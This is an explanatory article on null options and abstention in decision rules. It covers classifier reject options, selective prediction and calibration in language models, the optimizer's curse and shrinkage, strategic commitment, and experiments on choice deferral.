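# Null Actions and Abstention in Decision Rules

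## Forced choice, null options and abstention

A null option is a choice that selects none of the candidates, such as "none of these" on a form, a blank answer in an exam, or a robot standing still for a second. Many decision procedures have no null option. For example, an image classifier trained to tell cats from dogs might have only two outputs, "cat" and "dog". Given a photograph of a chair, it computes a number for each label and outputs the label with the larger number. It might label the chair a cat because the legs and upholstery match the cat photographs slightly better than the dog photographs.

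This classifier is a simple *decision rule*, a procedure that takes information about a case and outputs one option from a menu. "Cat" and "dog" are its *candidates*, the options other than the null option. It computes a number for each candidate, called the candidate's *score*. Because the menu contains only candidates, the classifier faces a *forced choice*, meaning it must output one of them whatever the photograph shows. Taking the highest score determines which candidate is better, but not whether either is any good.

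One might hope that the chair would at least get low scores. But classifiers usually convert their raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and the conversion throws away the overall level of the scores. With raw scores z₁, …, z_K for K candidates, the probability of candidate i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose the chair's raw scores are 1.2 for cat and 0.2 for dog. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 73% and 27%. Raw scores of −8.8 and −9.8 give the same percentages, because a constant added to every raw score cancels out of the fraction. Softmax also forces the probabilities to sum to 1, as *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) points out, so with two candidates the higher probability is always at least 50%.

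The 73% is therefore a probability on the assumption that the picture shows a cat or a dog. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this the closed set assumption, meaning that the classes in the training data are assumed to be the only ones that exist. Adding "chair" as an option would help only with pictures of chairs, and an unlimited number of other unknown classes would remain.

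With a thousand candidates instead of two, the probabilities can spread more thinly, so a low top probability might indicate an unfamiliar picture. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that rejecting pictures on this basis helps somewhat. Such rejection does not deal with "fooling images", which a network labels confidently although a person sees nothing of the kind in them. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that unfamiliar classes tend to get lower softmax probabilities, but that networks still confidently assign unknown things to known classes. The scores therefore carry some information about whether any candidate fits, but not enough to rely on.

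### Kinds of null option

A classifier can avoid a forced choice if it has an option to abstain. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) adds this as an extra label, which the model outputs when its prediction is likely to be wrong. The simplest test is whether the top probability falls below a fixed cut-off. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea back to at least 1970 and distinguishes two reasons for rejecting a case. In *ambiguity rejection*, the case falls where the candidates overlap, like a blurred animal that could be either a cat or a dog. In *novelty rejection*, the case is unlike the training data, like a chair shown to a cat-or-dog classifier. A cut-off on the top probability suits the blurred animal, because both probabilities should be near 50%, but it may miss the chair, because the model could still give one of the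 labels a high probability.

Null options go by different names in different fields. *Abstention* means declining to give an answer or take a requested action, as when a language model replies "I don't know" to a question about a stranger's birthday. *Deferral* is abstention that passes the case to another decision-maker, as when a screening program sends an unclear scan to a radiologist. A *no-op* is the null option for an agent acting over time. The agent does nothing for one step while its environment keeps changing. For example, a warehouse robot might wait for a person to cross its path.

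Unlike the cat-and-dog classifier, a language model has a null option from the start, because it produces text and can write "I don't know." *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) accordingly treats the model as an ordinary predictor and its decision to abstain as the reject option. The remaining problem is getting the model to abstain in the right cases.

### What an option is worth

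To compare a null option with a candidate, a decision rule needs a common currency. The usual one is *expected value*: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. For many years the SAT, the American college admission test, gave one point for a correct multiple-choice answer, took away a quarter of a point for a wrong one and gave nothing for a blank. A student whose answer has probability p of being correct could expect

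p − (1 − p)/4

points from writing it down. At p = 0.5 that comes to 0.375, which beats the blank. At p = 0.1 it comes to −0.125, and the student should leave the question alone. Somewhere between lies the *abstention threshold*, the probability of being correct below which abstaining is better than answering; Chow's rule, a formula from 1970, derives it from the costs involved.

An agent that acts over time faces such a choice at every step. Its *policy* is the decision rule that maps its observations to actions. Each step brings a *reward*, a number the designers use to express how well things are going. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect from that step onward (designers usually count later rewards for less). Suppose the warehouse robot loses 1 point by waiting and 100 points by hitting someone. If moving carries a 5% risk of a collision, the expected loss is 5 points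 and the no-op is the better action. If the risk is 0.5%, the expected loss is half a point and moving is better.

The robot's no-op has consequences, as null options generally do, and someone has to estimate them just as they would for any other candidate. A blank exam answer scores zero only by convention. A car whose software issues no command for one second at 100 km/h travels another 28 metres. A patient whose unclear scan is passed to a radiologist may wait several weeks for a reading. A rule that assigns "nothing" a value of zero out of habit can err in either direction, since inaction is sometimes far worse than a mediocre action and sometimes better than every other option.

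### Measuring a rule that may abstain

Accuracy alone is not enough to describe a rule that can abstain. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes such a rule in the standard way, as a pair of functions (f, g). The predictor f produces an answer, and the selector g outputs 1 to release it or 0 to abstain. *Coverage* is the probability that g outputs 1, or in practice the share of cases the rule answers. *Selective risk* is the average loss on the cases it answers. If a system takes 100 questions, answers 80 and gets 60 of those right, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 20/80, or 25%.

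A system can achieve low selective risk by answering only easy questions. If it answers just the easiest one, its risk will probably be zero. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* therefore compares methods at matched coverage, so that each answers the same share of questions. Very low coverage also leaves little data for estimating risk, and *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) warns against interpreting risk figures from fewer than 50 answered cases.

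A single figure can combine the two measures once someone decides how bad an error is. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one costs τ and an abstention counts as zero, where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the seriousness of errors. The average over all questions equals

coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ).

For the system above, whose answers are right 75% of the time, τ = 0.5 gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. That accuracy is too low at τ = 0.8, where the same answers give 0.8 × (−0.05) = −0.04 and the system would have done better to abstain throughout.

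All of this depends on the rule having a usable estimate of its own chance of being correct. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its size. If a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 at 60% and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0 and the error is 0.1.

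For abstention to work, a system must assign higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, which good calibration alone does not ensure. A system that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Calibration also tends to fail on unfamiliar inputs, where abstention would be most useful. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment by Ovadia and colleagues (2019) that corrupts test images at five levels of severity. Calibration error grew with the severity of the corruption across several datasets and several methods of estimating uncertainty. In a later example from the same book, Anthropic's AI model Claude was shown increasingly blurred versions of a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto. Its answers drifted from the correct bridge to Lake Como in Italy,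 while its stated confidence stayed between 60% and 90% and did not indicate which answers were right.

### Three causes of over-commitment

*Over-commitment* means choosing a candidate when the null option would have been better. *Over-abstention* is the opposite error. Over-commitment has three common causes that look alike to someone who sees only the choices: the null option is missing, it is scored so that it never wins, or it is scored soundly but the estimate that should trigger it is wrong.

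A badly designed form can remove the null option. Suppose the police show a witness six people and hand over a form with six boxes. If the culprit is not among them, one of the six will still look more like the culprit than the others, and a witness who ticks the best match will accuse an innocent person. The cat-and-dog classifier has the same problem. A seventh box for "not present" reduces it, but some witnesses who feel free to pick nobody will pass over a culprit they could have identified. *A Re-examination of the Effects of Biased Lineup Instructions in Eyewitness Identification* reports that instructions pressing witnesses to choose also raise the number of correct identifications.

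In statewide and presidential contests, Nevada voters can mark "None of these candidates". In the Republican presidential primary of February 2024, more voters chose it than Nikki Haley, a former US ambassador to the United Nations. Price, Cooper and Stern (2024), in *Nikki Haley loses resoundingly to ‘none of these candidates’ in Nevada primary*, note that the contest awarded no delegates, and that "none" also came first in congressional primaries in 1976 and 1978. Under state law, in Justia's *2025 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2025), only votes for named candidates count towards the result, but officials must also publish the tally for "none". The option lets voters register dissatisfaction, as lawmakers intended. As a decision rule, though, the election is still a forced choice among the named candidates, because "none" cannot win a nomination or an office, however many people choose it.

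Payoffs can disable a null option as thoroughly as a statute can. In 2014 the College Board, which runs the SAT, announced that it would stop deducting a quarter point for wrong answers (Los Angeles Times, *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers*, 2014). Without the deduction, on a simple count of correct answers, an answer with probability p of being right is worth p points and a blank is worth zero. A student with a 10% chance of being right, who was better off leaving the question blank under the old rules, should now answer, despite knowing no more than before. College Board's *How Scores Are Calculated* likewise advises that guessing is better than leaving a blank for most students. It may say "most" because the current scoring model also takes account of answer patterns that suggest guessing.

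Doctors have a null option that works, withholding treatment, but they can still over-commit if they misjudge the odds. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave written cases to 553 primary care practitioners in the United States. One case was a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. After a positive urine culture, the practitioners' median estimate of the probability of a urinary tract infection was 80%, while the scientific evidence put it between 0 and 8.3%. About 71% would have prescribed antibiotics. After a negative culture, the median estimate fell to 5% and only 8% would have prescribed them, so these practitioners were willing to do nothing when they thought infection unlikely.

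Most of the error came from the practitioners' estimates of the chance of infection before the test. A test result multiplies the odds of disease by a factor called the likelihood ratio, and the median ratio implied by the practitioners' answers was 9, which matches the evidence. If the chance of infection is 1%, the top of the evidence range, a factor of 9 turns odds of 1 to 99 into 9 to 99, a probability of 8.3%. If it is 20%, the practitioners' median guess, the same factor gives 69%. The pattern also appears outside American medicine. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians in Istanbul overestimated the chance of disease in all six scenarios they saw.

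Practitioners can overestimate the probability of a disease and still be right to treat it, because the decision also depends on the value of doing nothing. Morgan and colleagues also described a patient with signs of pneumonia. Based on the evidence, the probability of pneumonia after a negative chest X-ray was 10 to 19%. Practitioners again overestimated it, with a median estimate of 50%, and 73% would still have given antibiotics. But untreated pneumonia can kill, so even a 15% chance of it may justify antibiotics. The survey compared probabilities and did not weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of an unnecessary prescription.

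A rule can have more than one of these faults, and fixing one may only reveal another. If the cat-and-dog classifier is given an "unknown" label, it may still label the chair a cat. Perhaps its training rewarded lucky guesses but not "unknown", or perhaps the designers set a sensible confidence cut-off of 70% and the network assigned "cat" 73%. The output is the same in both cases, so finding the fault means checking which labels are available, then how training scored each answer, then how the network's confidence compares with its accuracy on similar pictures.

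## What a chooser loses without a null option

Suppose an investor must back one of three business proposals, which would lose $1 million, $2 million and $3 million. The best available choice loses $1 million, while keeping the money would lose nothing. If one of the proposals would instead make a $2 million profit, the right to keep the money would make no difference.

Let v₀ be the value of the null option and M the value of the best candidate. A chooser who knows these values gets M under forced choice and the larger of M and v₀ with a null option. The gain is v₀ − M when the best candidate is worse than nothing, and zero otherwise. On average it comes to

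value of the null option = E[max(0, v₀ − M)],

where E stands for the expected value. The result is never negative, and it is positive whenever there is some chance that every candidate is worse than the null option.

Suppose the true values of proposals, in millions of dollars, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean −1 and variance 1, and keeping the money is worth 0. About 16% of proposals would then make a profit. With a single proposal, having the null option is worth $1.08 million on average. This falls to $0.38 million with three independent proposals and $0.05 million with ten, because the best of ten makes a profit 82% of the time. Having ten proposals would not help in this way if they were near-copies of one bad proposal.

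The quality of the candidates matters even more than their number. If the mean were +1 instead of −1, the null option would add about 0.001 to a choice among three. The gain is also proportional to the stakes, so with a mean of −1 and values in billions of dollars, it would be $380 million for three proposals. A forced choice therefore loses the most when the candidates are few and mostly bad and the sums are large.

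### Choosing by noisy estimates

The investor in these calculations knows what each proposal is worth, but a real investor has only estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that an investor who picks the proposal with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. This is because picking the highest estimate favours proposals that happen to be overestimated as well as good ones.

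Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Write V for a true value and X for its estimate. Let w be the candidate with the highest estimate and b the one that is truly best. Then

X_w − V_w ≥ X_w − V_b ≥ X_b − V_b.

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as w, and the second because w's estimate is at least as high as b's. The last term averages zero because the estimate of b is unbiased, so the first term, the amount by which the winner falls short of its estimate, averages zero or more.

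When candidates have equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors, the expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two candidates, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the true values differ, but less than the 2006 paper reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the discrepancy to a fault in their simulation. With three candidates whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. Q-learning, a method for training agents, also takes the maximum of noisy estimates and so tends to overestimate.

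The investor now receives three proposals from the same distribution as before, with mean −1 and variance 1, and each estimate has an independent error of variance 1. The estimates then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or about +0.20, which is a small profit. The true value of that proposal averages about −0.40, a loss of $400,000.

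A null option helps a great deal here, but it does not solve the problem if the investor compares it with the raw estimates. The results below are averages over all decisions, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | How often it invests | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Always back the highest estimate | 100% | −0.40 |
| Back it only if the estimate exceeds 0 | 56% | −0.02 |
| Back it only if the estimate exceeds 1 | 22% | +0.07 |
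| Know the true values and back the best if it exceeds 0 | 40% | +0.23 |

The second rule backs a proposal only when its estimated value exceeds the value of keeping the money, yet it does slightly worse than rejecting every proposal, which would yield exactly 0. When the rule invests, the winning proposal's estimated value averages +0.93 and its true value averages −0.03. The null option is available and correctly valued, but the investor still invests too often because the proposals' estimates are too high.

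Selection can lead to overestimates even when there is only one proposal. An investor who acts on any estimate above zero selects the occasions when the estimate came out high. On those occasions, the estimate averages +0.83, against a true value of −0.08.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the curse is overrating the chosen option, not choosing badly. That is true of the investor who must back one of the three proposals. All three estimates are equally noisy, so the proposal with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and knowing about the curse would change only the investor's expectations. But if the investor can keep the money, the same overestimate can lead them to back a bad proposal when they should have refused all three.

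The problem gets worse when the null option has a precisely known value and competes with many candidates with noisy estimates. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, analyzes a similar auction in which ten bidders estimate the worth of one item. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. By the same arithmetic, a null option competing with nine equally good candidates would get the top score only once in 512 decisions.

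### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a distribution describing what the chooser expects of an option before evaluating it. The chooser then ranks the options by *posterior mean*, the expected true value given both the prior and the estimate. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage* because it pulls extreme estimates towards the prior average.

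In the investor's case, half the variance of the estimates comes from real differences between proposals and half from error. On average, then, half of any gap between an estimate and the mean of −1 is real. An estimate x lies x + 1 above the mean, so its posterior mean is

−1 + (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2.

This is positive only when x exceeds 1, which gives the third rule in the table. An estimate of 0.5 would pass the naive test, but it implies an expected loss of 0.25.

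The same reasoning gives a general bar. If candidates' true values have mean m and variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the chooser should act only when

x > v₀ + (σ²/τ²)(v₀ − m).

The second term is the extra margin required because a candidate's estimate is noisy. In the example it is 1 × 1 = 1. If the error variance were 4, the investor should require an estimate above 4. The formula does not depend on the number of candidates. If the prior is right and the errors are independent, each posterior mean already accounts for the chance that a high estimate is due to luck, so the investor does not need to discount further for considering ten proposals instead of three.

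The margin can also be negative. If the average proposal were worth +1, the bar for investing would fall to an estimate of −1. An investor who insisted on a positive estimate would then abstain too often, because a slightly negative estimate is only weak evidence against a proposal from a good pool.

Even with the correct threshold, the investor misses some profitable proposals. A proposal with an estimate of 0.5 has a 36% chance of being profitable, but the investor should still decline it. Better estimates would recover some of these cases. In the table, the gap between +0.07 and +0.23 is the loss caused by the remaining noise in the estimates.

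### Where the prior comes from

Shrinkage works this well only if the chooser knows the prior, and Ben-Haim asks how anyone is supposed to know it. Suppose the investor assumes that the average proposal breaks even, when it actually loses 1. The posterior mean becomes x/2, which has the same sign as x, so the investor makes the same decisions as with no correction. An investor who errs the other way and assumes a mean of −3 will set the bar at 3, invest in fewer than 1% of decisions and miss nearly all the available gain. The assumed mean largely determines the choice between acting and not acting, though it would not affect a choice among equally noisy candidates.

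One source for a prior is past decisions of the same kind. Online companies run thousands of experiments and can see how large the effects usually are. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work at Meta, use priors based on such data in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, but they warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, perhaps especially after selection. Their method adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity. An investor weighing a new kind of venture has no comparable record of past results.

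Shared errors are harder to remove. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field that all rely on the same estimate of the oil in the ground. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good. The expected disappointment from ranking the plans is smaller than it would be with independent errors, because the shared error gives no plan an advantage over the others. But the whole error still affects the comparison between drilling and not drilling.

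Adding more evaluators may not help with this. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Averaging their scores cuts the random noise to 29% of one evaluator's. The panel's scores become much more consistent but stay almost as biased, so they are a poor basis for deciding whether any candidate is good enough.

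Ranking can outperform a fixed bar when the average quality of the pool drifts without the selectors noticing. In one of Arbuzov's simulations, 100 candidates compete for ten places under these conditions. Taking the top ten captures 96% of the quality that an all-knowing selector would obtain, whatever the drift, while a bar set in advance captures between 64% and 85%, mostly because places go unfilled. Leaving those places empty is over-abstention if an ordinary candidate is better than an empty place, but filling all ten is a mistake if the weaker candidates would do harm.

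Correcting for bias can also go too far. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies companies that test several versions of a product and then choose which to launch. In what the paper calls a pick-the-best experiment, the company has no existing version and must launch one of those it tested. In a champion-challenger experiment, it can keep its current version, which is the null option. Correcting the winner's estimated performance for bias tends to make the estimate more variable, so the company may be unable to tell whether the winner beats the current version and may leave a real improvement unused.

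In their simulations, uncorrected averages worked best for minimising *regret*, the amount by which the chosen version falls short of the best one. When the versions were similar, cross-fitting worked best for predicting how well the winner would perform. It splits the data so that the company chooses a version and estimates its value from different observations. A company that must launch something can therefore choose by the uncorrected averages, but one that may keep its current version also needs to know how large the improvement is.

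### When an extra option hurts

An extra option cannot hurt a chooser who acts alone and values every option correctly, because adding an option never makes the best one available worse. People do not always behave this way when they may decline, but the theorem is sound.

Noisy estimates violate the first condition. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post explaining Smith and Winkler's result, describes ten boxes of gold coins labeled with estimates of their contents. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels can be wrong by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest reads 60. A person who trusts the labels gets 50 coins if offered only the first box, but 45 if offered all ten, because they choose the box marked 60. Shrinking the noisy estimates would prevent this loss.

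Better estimates do not help when another party reacts to the options the chooser has. Suppose a company has a market to itself and earns 10. A rival can stay out and earn nothing, or enter. If the rival enters, the company can either withdraw, earning 2 and letting the rival make a profit, or fight a price war that costs each side 5.

Once the rival has entered, the company does better to withdraw, because it gets 2 instead of −5. The rival can foresee this, so it enters, and the company gets 2. If the company were unable to withdraw, entry would lead to a price war and a loss of 5 for the rival, so the rival would stay out and the company would keep its 10. Being able to withdraw therefore leaves the company 8 worse off, even though withdrawing is the right decision whenever a rival enters.

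The advantage disappears if the rival does not know that the company cannot withdraw, or enters anyway. If the rival still enters with probability q, the company's expected payoff is 10(1 − q) − 5q, or 10 − 15q, which exceeds 2 only when q is below 8/15, about 53%.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would have to refuse, and a seller who knows this can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller can see it and the buyer cannot get out of it. If the seller has made a similar commitment to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale, although both would have gained from one.

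In real markets, companies can often withdraw. Suppose a company sells both tea and coffee to keep rivals out, and a new seller of coffee enters anyway. A price war over coffee would also pull down the price of tea, so the company may do better to drop coffee. Judd (1985), in *Credible Spatial Preemption*, showed that the prospect of withdrawal makes entry more attractive and can defeat an attempt to deter rivals by filling the market with products. The effect is stronger when the products are close substitutes and leaving costs little. But Murooka (2010), in *Credible Spatial Preemption Revisited in Entry-Exit Game*, found that for some entry costs a company can still deter a rival if it can build at least five stores, because it would keep at least two of them open after entry.

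Some games also leave everyone better off if players can opt out. In a *public goods game*, each player can pay 1 into a common pot, which is then multiplied and shared equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. With five players and a multiplier of 3, a contributor gets back only 0.60 of each 1 paid in. Each player therefore does better by paying nothing, but if everyone does this, they all earn nothing.

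*Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) lets players stay out of the game for a small fixed income. When too many players free-ride, staying out pays better and the groups shrink. In a group of two, a contributor gets back 1.50 for each 1 paid in, so contributing spreads again until larger groups form and free-riding returns. According to EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, an experiment published in 2003 confirmed these cycles.

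In the model where players meet at random and copy more successful players in proportion to the difference in payoff, the long-run average payoff equals the income from staying out. This is more than the zero they would get if everyone free-rode, but no more than they would get if the common pot had never existed. When players interact only with fixed neighbours and the multiplier is low, the average can fall below the income from staying out, because some players keep joining groups they would do better to avoid.

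## Choice theory and experiments with people

Economists usually describe a person's choices with a function C. For each menu A, C(A) is the set of options the person would be willing to pick. The standard theory includes an axiom called nonemptiness, under which C(A) contains at least one option whenever A does. The theory therefore cannot describe a shopper who looks at two laptops and buys neither, unless buying neither counts as a third option on the menu.

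Gerasimou (2018), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, drops the axiom that C(A) must be nonempty and treats an empty C(A) as a decision to defer. Gerasimou keeps the standard *weak axiom of revealed preference*, under which someone who picks x from a menu and passes over y must never pick y from a menu that also contains x. This axiom applies to the items people pick, not to their deferrals. Gerasimou argues that it is even more plausible here than usual, because a person who picks x when free to walk away probably does prefer it.

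Choosing nothing also differs from keeping what one has. A person who renews an insurance policy has chosen a policy. An uninsured person who looks at the same policies and buys none has rejected them all, even though being uninsured may be worse than any of them.

### Three reasons for choosing nothing

The simplest reason to choose nothing is that no option is good enough. In Gerasimou's model of undesirable options, a person takes the best item only if it beats a fixed threshold. For example, a tenant who would rather stay with her parents than pay more than $900 a month will reject flats at $1,000 and $1,100.

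A person may also be unable to compare the options. Under *maximally dominant choice*, the rule in Gerasimou's model of indecision, a person takes an item only if it is at least as good as every other item on the menu. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) reports that the economist Thomas Schelling went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there.

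In the overload model, a person defers when the menu is too complex and otherwise picks their favourite. Complexity might be the number of items or the time it takes to look through them. For example, a customer who is overloaded by more than three pairs of shoes will buy a pair when offered three, but will buy nothing if the shop adds a fourth, even if the fourth is the best.

An observer who sees a shopper leave empty-handed cannot tell which reason applies, but changing the menu can separate them.

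| Change to a menu from which the person took nothing | Undesirable options | Indecision | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer one of the items alone | Still takes nothing | Takes it | Takes it |
| Add an item better than all the others | Takes it if it beats the threshold | Takes it | Still takes nothing |

In some studies, people who had deferred choosing from a large menu started choosing again once it included a clearly superior item. Gerasimou notes that this fits indecision but not overload.

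One could instead treat "buy nothing" as an ordinary option with its own value, like keeping the money in the investor's choice. This works when the other options are undesirable, because the value of buying nothing serves as the threshold. But no fixed value fits both of Schelling's decisions, since he prefers an encyclopedia to nothing when it is the only one on the shelf, but buys nothing when a second one is next to it.

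Schelling's deferral was also over-abstention by his own standards, since he left without a book that he would rather have had than not. An indecisive or overloaded person might therefore do better if forced to choose. But they may still have a reason to defer, such as avoiding regret over picking the wrong item.

### Bewley's inertia rule

Preferences can also be incomplete because a person cannot put a number on a probability. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, represents such a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities. The person prefers x to y only if x has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Bewley also assumes *inertia*, meaning that the person leaves the status quo only for an option they prefer to it by this rule.

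Suppose a venture pays $100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and an investor believes the chance of success is between 30% and 60%. At a price of $40, the expected gain from buying is between −$10 and +$20, so the investor keeps the cash. The investor would buy only below $30, where the expected gain is positive for every probability in that range. Likewise, an investor who already owned the venture would sell only above $60. Between these prices, one keeps the cash and the other keeps the venture, although they hold the same beliefs. Bewley suggests that this may be why people who disagree about the future so rarely bet on it.

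Without inertia, the theory would allow any choice between options that the investor cannot rank. The investor might buy at $40 and later sell at $35, a certain loss of $5, because neither trade looks bad under every probability. Inertia rules out both trades, but Bewley says it is only consistent with rationality and does not follow from it. Inertia can also make the investor miss gains. If the true chance of success is 50%, refusing to pay $40 gives up $10 on average, and an investor with a wide enough range of probabilities would refuse almost everything.

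Bewley's rule is less cautious than maximally dominant choice when several options are better than the status quo. Suppose two ventures are both better than cash under every probability, but the investor cannot rank them against each other. Bewley's investor may take either one, while an investor who follows maximally dominant choice takes neither.

### Whether doing nothing is on the menu

All these theories assume a given set of options. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, points out that we cannot work out what a person will do from their beliefs and desires without also knowing their options. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, distinguishes a theory of options, which lists the things a person could do, from a decision theory, which ranks them. If an act is missing from the list, we cannot use the decision theory to judge whether performing it was rational. For example, a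 ranking of "turn left" and "turn right" does not cover a hiker who stops at the junction.

Schwarz proposes two conditions that help settle whether doing nothing belongs on the list of options. Under the *Ability* condition, something is an option only if a decision available to the person would bring it about. A person who has fallen out of a helicopter cannot decide to stay in the air, so staying in the air should not be on the list. Under the *Cover* condition, the list must provide for everything the person could bring about by deciding. The hiker can decide to stand still, so standing still should be on the list.

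Whether a null act counts as an option is less clear if the chooser does not know about it, as when a witness does not realise that she may pick nobody from a police lineup. One proposal counts an act as an option only if the person believes she can do it. Koon leans towards asking what she ought to believe given her evidence. By that standard, a witness who skipped the instructions still had the option of picking nobody.

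### Experiments on deferral

In 1992, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested whether people defer a choice because it is hard. In one experiment, which Shafir and colleagues describe, students imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale on CD players. When the shop had only a Sony for $99, 66% said they would buy it and 34% said they would wait. When it also had a better Aiwa for $169, 27% chose each player and 46% said they would wait. When it had the Sony and an inferior Aiwa for $105, only 24% said they would wait.

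A shopper who sees two good offers might reasonably expect to find more elsewhere, but that could not explain the results of another experiment, with 80 students. Each student had earned $1.50 and could swap it for a prize worth a little over $2. When the only prize was a metal pen, 75% swapped. When students could choose between that pen and a pair of plastic pens, only 47% swapped for either.

Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, found a similar pattern in students' hypothetical purchases. In one study, 300 students first saw the same five products in each category, so that they would learn nothing new about the market from the later menu. When the menu had one laptop, 32% did not choose it. With two about equally attractive laptops, 46% to 48% chose neither, depending on how much the laptops differed. With one good and one inferior laptop, only 12% chose neither.

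Dhar concluded that people defer when options are close in overall appeal, whether or not the trade-offs between them are complicated. In a study with 190 students, people did not defer significantly more or less often when two products differed on four features instead of two. In another, 30 students thought aloud as they decided. When the two products were equally attractive, students who deferred expressed an average of 2.6 favourable thoughts about one and 2.4 about the other, while those who chose expressed 2.6 about the product they picked and 1.4 about the one they rejected.

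More recent evidence casts doubt on these results. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, reanalysed published data, ran 40 direct and conceptual replications with 26,703 participants, and found no robust link between conflict and deferral. Simonson also co-wrote the 1993 review that made the original experiments widely known. The CD player example illustrates what indecision could look like, but it is poor evidence of how common indecision is.

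Better support for the indecision model comes from experiments with real goods. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) showed students every possible menu of two to five headsets from a set of five. Some students had to choose each time, while others could decline. One student in four would receive a headset from a randomly selected menu, and declining at that menu cost them £1 in one experiment and 50p in another. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6.

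Students who could decline were generally more consistent in their choices than students who had to choose. Maximally dominant choice also explained their behaviour better than the standard theory, in which people can rank every option. In the first experiment, students could try the headsets before making a final choice, so some may have deferred to get more information. The second experiment didn't let them do this. The gap in consistency narrowed during the sessions, partly because students who had to choose seemed to learn what they liked.

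### What forcing a choice does to the results

Forcing a choice can also change which item is most popular. People often favour a middle option. Shafir and colleagues describe an experiment in which people split evenly between cameras at $170 and $240, but 57% chose the $240 camera when a third, at $470, was also available. In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson found that the middle option's advantage shrinks when people may choose none of the items. One explanation is that choosing a compromise and choosing nothing are both ways to avoid a difficult choice. A company that forces customers to choose in a survey could therefore overestimate demand for its mid-priced model.

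Health researchers face the same problem in *discrete choice experiments*, surveys in which people repeatedly choose between hypothetical treatments or programmes. In *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014) asked 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes to choose between two lifestyle programmes nine times with the option to refuse both and nine times without it. About 21% refused every time they could. The forced choices alone would not have shown that these patients might not want any programme.

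But an opt-out gives researchers less information about the programmes. As *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* points out, someone who opts out reveals nothing about how they weigh one feature against another. *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments* recommends asking two questions instead. Participants first choose between the programmes, then say whether they would take up either if they were free to refuse.

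### Goalkeepers who dive

Soccer goalkeepers facing a penalty must commit to a move before they can clearly see where the ball is going. In *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (2007), Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues analysed 286 penalties. The goalkeepers stayed in the centre only 6% of the time, although 29% of the kicks went there. They saved a third of the kicks when they stayed and about 13% when they dived.

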